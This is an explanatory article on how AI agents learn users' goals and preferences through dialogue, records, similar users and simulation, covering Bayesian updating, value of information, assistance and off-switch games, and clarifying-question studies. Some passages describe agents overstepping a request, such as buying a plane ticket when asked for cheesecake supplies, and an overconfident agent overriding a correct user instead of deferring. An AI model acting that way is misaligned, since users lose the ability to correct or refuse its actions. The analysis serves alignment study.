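# How an AI agent learns what its user wants: dialogue, existing data, similar users and simulation

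## Four ways for an agent to learn what a person wants

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The person's instruction rarely covers everything they care about, so the agent has to find out the rest or guess it. It can learn what the person prefers by asking them questions or offering them choices, which is called preference elicitation, or it can use methods that don't involve asking them anything.

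The request "book me a flight to Lisbon" gives the destination but leaves open the date, the departure airport, the price the user would accept, how much they would mind a six-hour layover, and whether the agent may pay at once or should show the options first. The agent can find some of these details itself, for instance by looking up the date of a conference in the user's calendar. Others depend on preferences or intentions that only the user can settle. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, draws this distinction and describes getting an agent to pursue the right goals as one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents.

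Even a request that sounds complete can leave out what matters. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that is ordered to make a cup of tea and uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but did not think to say so. The paper calls a stated goal misaligned when some sequence of actions achieves it without achieving the true goal. By that definition the Lisbon request is badly misaligned, since a 5 a.m. departure with two changes satisfies it. In a more expensive hypothetical case from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, a user asks for the supplies to bake a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan.

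Agents fail differently depending on whether the goal or a constraint is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete task descriptions, found that a missing or ambiguous goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, in part because some agents stopped to request the information. With a missing or ambiguous constraint, the share of completed tasks fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73. The second failure is more awkward for a user, who may receive a finished booking and notice the problem only at the airport.

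A goal is an outcome the person wants in a task, such as reaching Lisbon as cheaply as possible. A preference is a ranking of options, such as a direct flight at 180 euros over a one-stop flight at 120. A value is a lasting reason behind many preferences, such as thrift or wanting to be home with one's children in the evening. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a list of past choices is an incomplete guide to their preferences or values. A user model, or profile, is what an agent believes about one person's goals, preferences and circumstances. It may be stored as a page of notes in plain English or as a few numbers. "Believes" is shorthand here for the probabilities or statements the agent acts on.

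### The four sources

Dialogue is the most direct source. It includes the user's original request, answers to the agent's questions, later corrections and ordinary remarks. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an agent booked flights from conversational requests and used each request to revise its estimate of how much the user cared about carrier, price and other features. It could then use that estimate to choose among flights the user had not commented on. Dialogue takes up the user's time, and it works poorly for goals the user has not yet formed.

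Existing records are whatever the person has already produced, such as past bookings, emails, calendar entries and purchases. Using them takes no effort from the user but can expose a good deal of private information, because an inbox holds far more than travel preferences, including things other people wrote. Records also show what someone chose but not why, and behaviour alone can mislead an agent about the person's goals.

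An agent can also use the preferences of similar people to predict what a user wants. Online shops have long done this through collaborative filtering, which compares people by what they chose or how they rated things. Using data from other people helps most in a cold start, when the agent has no data yet about a new user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on cooking tasks with simulated users, who had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Giving the agent other users' profiles as examples raised the share of a new user's preferences that it satisfied from 49.5% to 56.0%. This is a modest gain, and the approach helps people with unusual tastes less.

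Simulation means building a model that answers as the user would and asking it about the options. A full version of this is a digital twin, a model set up to answer as one particular person would. A lighter version uses a language model only to predict how someone with a given goal would respond to a given question. Simulated answers are quick and easy to get whether or not they are right, so someone has to check them against the real person at some point.

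### Bayes' rule, with one booking as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a common way to describe what all four sources contribute. The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible goal before it takes in a piece of evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the person had the goal. Multiplying the two for each goal, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence. For a goal *g* and evidence *e*:

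P(*g* | *e*) = P(*e* | *g*) × P(*g*) / P(*e*)

The term P(*e*) is the sum of P(*e* | *g*) × P(*g*) over all the goals under consideration. When more evidence arrives, the old posterior becomes the new prior and the calculation repeats.

Similar people supply the prior, P(*g*). If most travellers of a certain kind want the cheapest fare, it is sensible to start by assuming that a new one probably does too. Dialogue and records supply the evidence, *e*. Simulation supplies the likelihood, P(*e* | *g*), by predicting what a person with goal *g* would say or do. A good enough simulation can also predict the person's choice directly, without this calculation.

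Suppose the Lisbon traveller wants either the cheapest flight or the quickest, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 for "cheapest". It then finds a past booking in which the traveller paid extra for a direct flight. Someone who wants the cheapest flight would do that with probability 0.2, and someone who wants the quickest would do it with probability 0.8.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the past booking | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
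|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest flight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37 |
| Quickest flight | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63 |

One booking has reversed the agent's best guess. The reversal depends on the likelihoods, which vary with circumstances. If the user's employer paid for the earlier trip, even a thrifty person might well have taken the direct flight. Raising that likelihood from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a posterior of 0.64 for "cheapest", only slightly below the prior.

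*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a similar flight task to test how well language models infer a user's preferences without special training. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chose among three flights that differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the assistant had to predict the choice before learning the answer. There were 624 possible users, each with fixed likes and dislikes. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, starting from equal probabilities for all 624, predicted 58% of new choices correctly after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, where guessing gives 33%. Human participants in the assistant's role reached 47%. The models are old by now, but the type of error is instructive. According to *Teaching LLMs to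 reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Such a rule acts as a prior so strong that no past booking can change it.

Qiu and colleagues trained the small open model Gemma 2 on the guesses of the Bayesian program, including the wrong ones from early rounds, and its accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 76%. Training on the users' true choices raised it only to 61%. The researchers had suspected this would happen because the program's early guesses reflect how little it knows at that point, while the true choices contain information that no assistant could have had yet. A follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), found that the Bayes-trained model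 made the same recommendation as the ideal program 84% of the time, against 69% for the model trained on true choices. When the Bayes-trained model differed from the program, it tended to choose the program's second choice rather than its last. All of these users were simulated and always picked the flight that scored best on their fixed preferences. Real travellers are less consistent, so the 81% ceiling applies to an easier problem than the one a deployed agent faces.

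### When a question is worth asking

With 0.63 on "quickest", the agent could simply book the quickest flight. It could also ask. Decision theory compares the two through the value of information, the amount by which an answer should improve the final decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for language-model agents in three steps. The value of acting now is the expected value of the best available action:

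V(*b*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *b*(*g*) × U(*g*, *a*)

Here *b*(*g*) is the agent's current probability for goal *g*, and U(*g*, *a*) is how good action *a* is for a person with that goal. For a question *q*, the agent considers each possible answer *y*, works out what its probabilities would be after hearing it, and averages the value of acting on them:

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*, *b*) × V(*b* after *y*) − V(*b*)

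The agent asks the user *q* when VoI(*q*) exceeds the cost *c* of asking, and otherwise acts. Dong and colleagues estimate the chance of each answer by having the language model predict what a user with each possible goal would reply, which is the lighter form of simulation described above.

Suppose the right booking is worth 100 to the user and the wrong one 0. If the agent acts now, it books the quickest flight, with an expected value of about 63. If it first asks "cheapest or quickest?" and the user answers truthfully, it always makes the right booking, worth 100. The question is therefore worth up to about 37, and the agent should ask if interrupting the user does less harm than that. Before the agent found the past booking, it would have booked the cheapest flight, with an expected value of 70, so the question was worth only 30. The past booking made asking more valuable because it contradicted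 the prior and left the agent less sure. A second booking of the same kind, if independent of the first, would lower the probability that the user wants the cheapest flight to 0.13 and the value of asking to 13.

Answers are not always reliable. If the user's reply matches their real goal nine times in ten, asking gives an expected value of 90, and the question is worth 27. If the reply matches less than 63% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would do better to book the quickest flight whatever the user says. A question is also worth nothing if its answer could not change the booking, however much it reveals about the user. This is why the definition of a clarifying question requires that the answer could change what the agent does.

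A simpler and common approach is to ask until the agent's confidence passes some threshold. This ignores the stakes. Confidence of 63% may be plenty for choosing a seat but far too little for buying a non-refundable ticket. Dong and colleagues compared the approaches on flight recommendation, online shopping and a guessing game. The game mixed two tasks: naming an animal (worth 1 if correct) and diagnosing an illness from a patient's conversation with a doctor (worth 10). Their value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty tested in the guessing game, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so it was still asking when it should have stopped. The models' stated probabilities were also less accurate for illnesses than for animals, and inaccurate probabilities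 make the calculated value of information inaccurate too.

When mistakes are easy to correct, acting without asking can be better. Suppose the ticket has free cancellation, and the burden on the user is 5 for answering a question and 10 for correcting a wrong booking. Asking yields 95. Booking the quickest flight and waiting for a complaint yields about 96, because the user has to step in only 37% of the time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that makes this comparison and tested it on ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct an answer after receiving it, the agent asked less and the total of questions and corrections fell, while that total rose with every other method they tested. In the cooking tasks, the agent satisfied about as many preferences as one that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

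Ordinary agents ask too rarely by this standard. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, separates missing details that the agent could find in the user's history from details that only the user knows. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Between 60% and 77% of the questions agents asked were necessary. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which has computer-using agents serve simulated people of different kinds, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%; no other model passed 5%. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. A question can also do harm. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website's data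 was for 2024. All four runs failed, though the original request had succeeded without any question.

### The assistance game

An agent that aims to get the user what the user wants can use the value of information to decide when a question is worth asking. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes that aim in a model now usually called the assistance game. A human and a robot act in a shared world, and a parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot cannot observe it directly and has only a prior over its possible values. At each step both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and θ.

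An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour by assuming that they act optimally. If a robot adopted that reward function as its own, then after watching someone make coffee each morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, so it learns to bring the person coffee. The game also drops the assumption that people do a task the same way whether or not the robot is watching. A person can teach the robot more by showing it where the spare beans are than by making coffee efficiently.

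In a small example from the same work, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.53, a slight liking for paperclips. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. A robot with no initial leaning would read this as a liking for paperclips of unknown strength and make 90 of them, for a total of 48.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.06 less, and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, although neither is written into the rules. For the robot, asking a question is another action that has no value in itself but leads to better choices later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint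 strategy needs only the current state of the world and the robot's current probabilities for θ, so an accurate user model can replace the whole history of the interaction.

The same uncertainty gives the agent a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues let a robot choose between acting at once, switching itself off, and proposing the action and waiting for the human to decide whether to stop it. They proved that if the human decides rationally, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about θ.

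In the Lisbon example, suppose the quickest ticket is non-refundable. Compared with having no ticket, it leaves the user 60 better off if they want the quickest flight and 40 worse off if they want the cheapest. Buying it at once has an expected value of about 23. Proposing it and letting the user refuse is worth about 38, because the user will refuse exactly when the purchase would leave them worse off. The agent needs no separate rule to obey the user, since it does better by the user's own measure when the user can say no.

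The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes or the agent is very sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the ticket example, proposing beats buying at once only if the user makes the right decision more than 72% of the time. An agent that gives "quickest" a probability of 0.95 would defer only to a user who makes the right decision more than about 97% of the time. If that 0.95 is wrong, the agent will override a user who is right nine times in ten, and will calculate that it has no reason to ask.

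## Asking questions before acting: the GATE experiments

An agent can use the value-of-information calculation to decide whether a question is worth asking. The calculation does not generate the questions, and it assumes that people can answer them usefully. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested both points on 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions a person in free text. The transcript then goes into the prompt of a model that predicts the person's decisions.

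The usual alternatives leave more of the work to the user. Users can write a description of what they want, but it may be ambiguous. Someone who writes that they like tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. Users can also label examples, which may be chosen at random. In active learning, an algorithm instead picks examples from a fixed pool because their labels should be informative. GATE combines the free text of written descriptions with the back-and-forth of active learning.

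Li and colleagues had GPT-4 generate three kinds of question. The first asked the person to judge an invented example, such as the title and summary of an article on fusion cuisine. The second was a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" The third was open-ended, for instance about the person's hobbies and what they liked about them. People could answer all three at any length. The researchers had also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or followed the person's latest remark and lost track of the task.

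### Three tasks, five minutes each

The first task was content recommendation, where the model had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would want to read. The second was moral reasoning about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The researchers wrote 28 test scenarios in which, for example, the thief might be starving or might be taking back bread that someone had stolen from them. The third was email validation, where the model had to predict which of 54 strings a person would consider well-formed email addresses, whether or not they met the official standard. This task doesn't involve personal taste, but people have different and often incomplete ideas of the rules.

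Li and colleagues preregistered their experiments and analyses. Each participant did one task with one method, with 19 to 31 people per combination, and spent up to five minutes on the questions, the examples or the written description. Participants then judged every test case in their task, and the model predicted those judgments from what they had provided earlier. Written descriptions were a comparison method in all three tasks. Labelled examples, random or actively chosen, were a comparison method only in content recommendation, because the other two tasks had no large pool of examples.

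For each test case, the model gave a probability that the person would say yes. The score, p(correct), is the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. For example, a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the person says yes and 0.2 if they say no. The researchers calculated how far this score had risen at each minute above its level before any interaction, then took the area under the resulting curve. A method that learns the same amount sooner therefore scores higher on this measure.

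Open-ended questions beat every non-GATE method in content recommendation and email validation, and matched written descriptions in moral reasoning. In the first two tasks, all three kinds of question improved on having no information, though in email validation only questions about invented examples did so by a statistically significant margin. Part of GATE's lead in email validation came from the written descriptions being weak, as the model did slightly worse with them than with no information. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu.

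GATE's advantage was largely speed. When the researchers compared only the final scores after five minutes, GATE still tended to score higher, but the difference was often not significant. They conclude that its scores rise quickly and then level off, so further questions may not be worthwhile.

Participants rated the mental demand of each method from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. They also overestimated how well their own descriptions covered their preferences. In content recommendation, their average rating of this coverage was 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. The questions raised considerations that people had not thought of, more so in the moral and email tasks than in content recommendation. This could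 have changed their opinions, but people who had answered questions made similar judgments to those who had written descriptions.

### What newer models do

A June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to the later GPT-4o, open-ended questions kept their lead in content recommendation but lost it in email validation, because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. For example, one user said that an address needs no full stop after the @ sign, but then accepted an ordinary address. GPT-4 had predicted that the user would accept it, but GPT-4o had not. The open model Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4, but tended to stay on one topic. After a user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, it asked about running as preparation for an apocalypse.

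*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simulated user opened with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when it wanted a toy excavator. The model could talk to the user for up to 15 turns and then had to pick the intended task from 15 similar candidates. On average the models picked correctly in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks, compared with 7% for guessing. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions usually stopped asking within two turns. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what they can do.

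The researchers also had 50 people play the assistant for five shopping items, with more specific opening requests. People found the right product 48% of the time, against 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. With so few sessions, their lead over the best model could be due to chance. In a more informative comparison, the models read transcripts of people's conversations instead of their own, and the median model's accuracy rose to 49.5%. The models could therefore draw the right conclusion from a good conversation, but they asked poor questions.

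More recent models can also ask too much. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet logic problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. A question was necessary only if no single action was right under every possible preference. GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response in 93% of cases, but 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it could already have acted, as did 468 of Claude's 551. On *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in under a quarter of its runs. The results probably differ because two of the four permitted responses to the logic problems were questions, whereas an agent working on a website has to notice for itself that something is missing. Spelling out what a response had to contain also raised the share of closely matched problem pairs that GPT-6 Astra got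 entirely right, from 77% to 98%.

### Choosing a question by expected information gain

GATE's prompt told GPT-4 to generate the most informative question, but nothing in the system measured how informative a question was. Information theory supplies a measure. The entropy of the agent's probabilities over the user's possible goals expresses how uncertain it is, in bits:

H = −Σ P(*g*) × log₂ P(*g*)

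Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain of the goal. With four equally likely goals it is 2 bits, the number of perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. The expected information gain of a question *q* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer *y*:

EIG(*q*) = H − Σ P(*y* | *q*) × H(after *y*)

Suppose the Lisbon traveller wants either the cheapest or the quickest flight, with or without a checked bag, and the agent considers all four combinations equally likely. Asking "Cheapest or quickest?" leaves two combinations whichever answer the traveller gives, while asking "Do you want the cheapest flight with no checked bag?" leaves one if the answer is yes and three if it is no.

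| Split | Average entropy after the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 1 = 1 bit |
| Three and one | ¾ × 1.58 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 1.19 bits | 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits |

The second question could identify what the user wants immediately, but three times in four it leaves three possibilities. Asking about one combination at a time would take 2.25 questions on average, while asking "cheapest or quickest?" and then "will you check a bag?" always takes two. If the user's reply is wrong one time in ten, the information gained from "cheapest or quickest?" falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

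When answers are reliable, the expected gain from a question equals the entropy of its answer, so the best question is the one whose answer the agent can least predict. Li and colleagues used entropy to check that their tasks were worth asking about. Participants' yes-or-no judgments had an average entropy of 0.77 bits per test case, out of a possible 1, so people disagreed enough for a model to benefit from knowing about the individual user.

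Unlike the value of information, information gain ignores how much an answer would improve the agent's decision. If every fare to Lisbon includes a checked bag, asking whether the user wants one still yields 1 bit, but the answer cannot change the booking. Information gain suits the early stage of a conversation, when the agent does not yet know which decisions it will face. For example, a news service will have to rank articles that have not been written yet.

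The probabilities used in the calculation may come partly from other users. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, OPEN, that combined a language model with Bayesian methods to choose informative questions about news preferences. OPEN learned people's preferences better than either component alone, but it could only ask them to compare two options on a fixed list of features.

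Like the value of information, a fall in entropy is misleading when the model's probabilities are poor. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-9B reduced its entropy over the shopping candidates by 0.29 on average, on a scale where 1 is complete uncertainty. But it chose the right product only 15% of the time, and in 53% of conversations it ended up wrong but relatively confident. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes, its entropy fell by only 0.15, but it was right 24% of the time and confidently wrong in 19% of conversations.

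### Training models to ask

Ordinary training may discourage models from asking questions. Companies commonly train chat models on the judgments of people who compare two possible replies and pick the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that these people tend to prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. The benefit of a question appears only later in the conversation, after the rater has made the comparison.

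Their remedy is to simulate the later turns. They took factual questions to which human annotators had given several different answers, and for each answer they simulated a user who had that answer in mind. Each simulated user replied to the proposed clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. The score of the clarifying question was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected:

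score(*q*) = (number of users who get their expected answer after *q*) / (number of users)

A direct answer is scored the same way, but without the extra exchange. If three of five users meant American football and two meant soccer, a direct answer about American football scores 0.6. A question that separates the two groups, followed by correct answers, scores 1. When a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so the model learns not to ask questions that don't improve the score.

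Zhang and colleagues trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way. The models scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher than with training on ordinary comparisons, on a measure of how well their final answers covered what different users wanted. They also became 3% more accurate at deciding when they needed to ask the user a question. These gains are small, and they were measured on short factual questions, where a user's intention can be stated in a few words.

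STaR-GATE extends the idea to open requests and personal preferences. The training uses three models. A Questioner, Mistral 7B, receives a task such as recommending a wine to go with steak. A Roleplayer answers its questions based on a description of an invented person, which the Questioner does not receive. An Oracle, GPT-4, receives the description and writes the ideal response for that person.

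For each pairing of a task and a person, the Questioner holds ten conversations of up to three rounds. The program keeps the one that makes the Oracle's response most probable according to the original Mistral model. If the transcript reveals that the person is vegetarian, for example, a vegetarian recipe becomes easier to predict. The program then trains the Questioner on the best conversations and repeats the process with new tasks and people. In symbols, the Questioner learns to maximise the average of

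log P(*ideal response* | *task*, *conversation*)

After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original on 72% of tasks. A model trained only to ask good questions became worse at answering, because the objective didn't reward it for ceasing to ask, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on responses from its previous version. Training it on the Oracle's ideal responses instead led it to make things up, presumably because those responses drew on facts about the person that had not come up in the conversation.

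Only part of the improvement came from information about the particular person. In a control condition, where the answers in the transcript came from a different invented person, the ideal response still became more probable during training, but it stayed well below the level reached with the right person's answers. All the people in the experiment were invented. Li and colleagues had compared simulated people with real participants and found that the questioning methods ranked in roughly the same order with both for news articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments.

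### When the user will answer only a few questions

Li and colleagues defined the aim of elicitation as a trade-off between how well the agent's behaviour matches what the person wants and how much effort the person spends, measured in minutes or words typed. Their participants stayed for the five minutes they were paid for, but ordinary users can leave whenever they like.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model for that situation, using image generation as the task. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. At the end, the assistant wrote a new description and was rewarded for the share of hidden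 details it included, so recovering seven out of ten earned 0.7. Because the number of questions is limited, asking about something trivial uses up a turn that could have recovered something else.

When the simulated user was patient and the assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. Without asking questions, it guessed 14% of the details after training and 15% before, so the gain came from its questions. The researchers also trained a version on impatient users, who stopped replying at an unpredictable point. They expected it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first, but it did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones, recovering 66% of the details against 69%. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they generally stopped too early, and the share of details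 they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then tested the patient-trained version on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they liked. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. Between the first request and the final image, similarity to the photograph increased roughly twice as much with the trained assistant, though both gains were small (0.016 against 0.0085 on a scale that runs up to 1).

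The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but the whole exchange averaged 267 words instead of 195 because its questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer. Pranav M R and colleagues did not ask participants how tiring they found the exchange. Participants could also look up the answer to any question in the photograph, which they had in front of them throughout, whereas someone planning a holiday has nothing comparable to consult.

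Making each answer a single click also reduces the effort. Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose this design in *Choice Vectors* after two failed attempts to collect people's preferences for how an AI model should behave. The first version was a long survey. Few people completed it, and some disliked handing over sensitive information without a clear purpose. The second was a chat, and about 20% of users gave up after a few exchanges. In the third, users saw two statements at a time, such as "Keep communication casual and friendly" and "Maintain professional distance", and had to pick one.

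In a pilot, 20 people went through about ten such pairs, usually in under three minutes. Watson and colleagues report that the format more than halved the number of people who dropped out. For several participants, they also adjusted a language model's internal activity towards the person's taste, and 70% to 85% of participants felt that the style had moved closer to what they wanted. But that adjustment relied on sample texts that the participants had liked or disliked, so the result is little evidence of how much the binary choices had captured. Ten choices between two options can yield at most 10 bits of information, and they cannot reveal a preference that no one thought to write a pair about. Open-ended questions can reveal such preferences, which may be why they led to the best predictions of people's judgments in the GATE experiments, even though yes-or-no questions were less work.

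### Questions make users check less

In the GATE experiments, and in most later ones, a question counts as a success if it improves the agent's output. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how clarifying questions affect the user. They gave 180 people a chat assistant for everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car or arranging a group dinner. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

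Each scenario contained three smaller decisions, each with one fixed requirement and one open preference. For the smart lock, installation had to happen within a week, and the user could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preference in two of the three decisions. The researchers assembled the recommendations from paragraphs generated in advance by language models, and planted one error in two of every three. Each error broke a fixed requirement, never a preference the user had just given. For example, a user who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a recommendation for self-installation with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

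People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted more of what they read.

| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged, no questions | Accepted unchanged, after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Contains an error | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and faulty recommendations, so the questions made people more willing to accept recommendations but no better at telling good ones from bad. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the error was in a decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the other decision. They pointed out the error in 23% of cases when they had been asked about the decision and in 37% when they had not. Being asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves apparently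 made people feel that everything about the installation was settled, including the delivery date.

Some of the change was beneficial. People who had answered questions asked for changes on grounds of taste less often (in 11% of cases instead of 19%), were more satisfied and felt better understood. They didn't trust the assistant more in general, but they saw less need to double-check its plans. About four in five of all participants had said they always or often check details themselves when they use AI.

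Zheng and colleagues cannot say whether the effect came from being asked or from seeing one's own choice reflected in the recommendation, because the two went together in their experiment, as they do in real assistants. The participants also did not have to live with the apartment or the car. The result still weakens the safeguard in the off-switch argument, which depends on the user refusing bad proposals. If an agent asks about seat preferences and then proposes a flight on the wrong day, it has made the user less likely to notice the date. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run additional checks on the parts of a recommendation they have asked about, since they have a record of those parts.

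## Ranking possible goals during a conversation: the GOOD method

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), which lists the user's possible goals in plain English. It ranks them after each exchange with the user and changes the list as the conversation goes on. People can read the list to see which goals the agent ranks highest, whereas the model that predicted people's decisions in the GATE experiments kept no record of possible goals.

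### A game without a fixed list of goals

In the basic assistance game, the human's goal stays the same and the robot knows every possible goal in advance. Neither assumption holds when shopping for a cake, because the user's goal changes along the way and no designer could list every version of it beforehand. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, adds "no dairy" after a question from the agent, and later asks for particular brands.

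Their open-universe assistance game replaces the single hidden parameter θ with a set of goals, *G*, whose number and content can change at every step. The reward is the number of current goals that the state of the world, *s*, satisfies:

R(*s*, *G*) = number of goals *g* in *G* that *s* satisfies

Once the flour is in the cart, the goal of buying it is met and drops out of the set. The name comes from earlier work on planning with an unknown number of objects, such as when an agent shops in a store whose stock it has never seen.

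Counting goals treats them all as equally important. A vanilla cake for 12 made with butter satisfies two of the user's three goals, and so does a dairy-free vanilla cake that feeds six, so the two score the same even if the user has a milk allergy. The framework could accommodate weights or strict constraints, but Ma and colleagues use the simple count. No program can solve the game exactly because the possible goals are endless, so GOOD approximates a solution. Ma and colleagues don't claim that it finds the best strategy or eventually settles on the right goals.

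### One round of the 2024 algorithm

Each round starts with an exchange in which the agent asks an open question and the user replies. GOOD then goes through its list of goals. For each one, it prompts a language model to play a person who has that goal, and reads off how probable the user's actual words would be coming from that person. The model doesn't need to write anything. Language models assign a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), so the log probability of a message *u* is a sum:

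log P(*u* | *g*) = Σ log P(token *i* | *g*, conversation so far, earlier tokens of *u*)

If the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", the message "I'd like something sweet" is more probable if the user wants cocoa. The probabilities of the message given each goal are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Any whole sentence has a very low probability, so GOOD rescales the likelihoods to add up to 1 across the list, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

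Suppose an agent is buying ingredients for a dessert and has three goals on its list. The user says, "Nothing too sweet, please."

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the message | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.29 ≈ 0.17 |
| Lemon drizzle cake | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.29 ≈ 0.62 |
| Carrot cake | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.29 ≈ 0.21 |

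The lemon cake moves from second place to first. The published pseudocode is slightly simpler than this calculation, because it ranks goals by their likelihoods alone and doesn't carry the previous ranking forward, effectively giving every goal the same prior in each round. Earlier remarks still affect the ranking, but only because the transcript is in the model's prompt while it plays each person. With equal priors, the example would give 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

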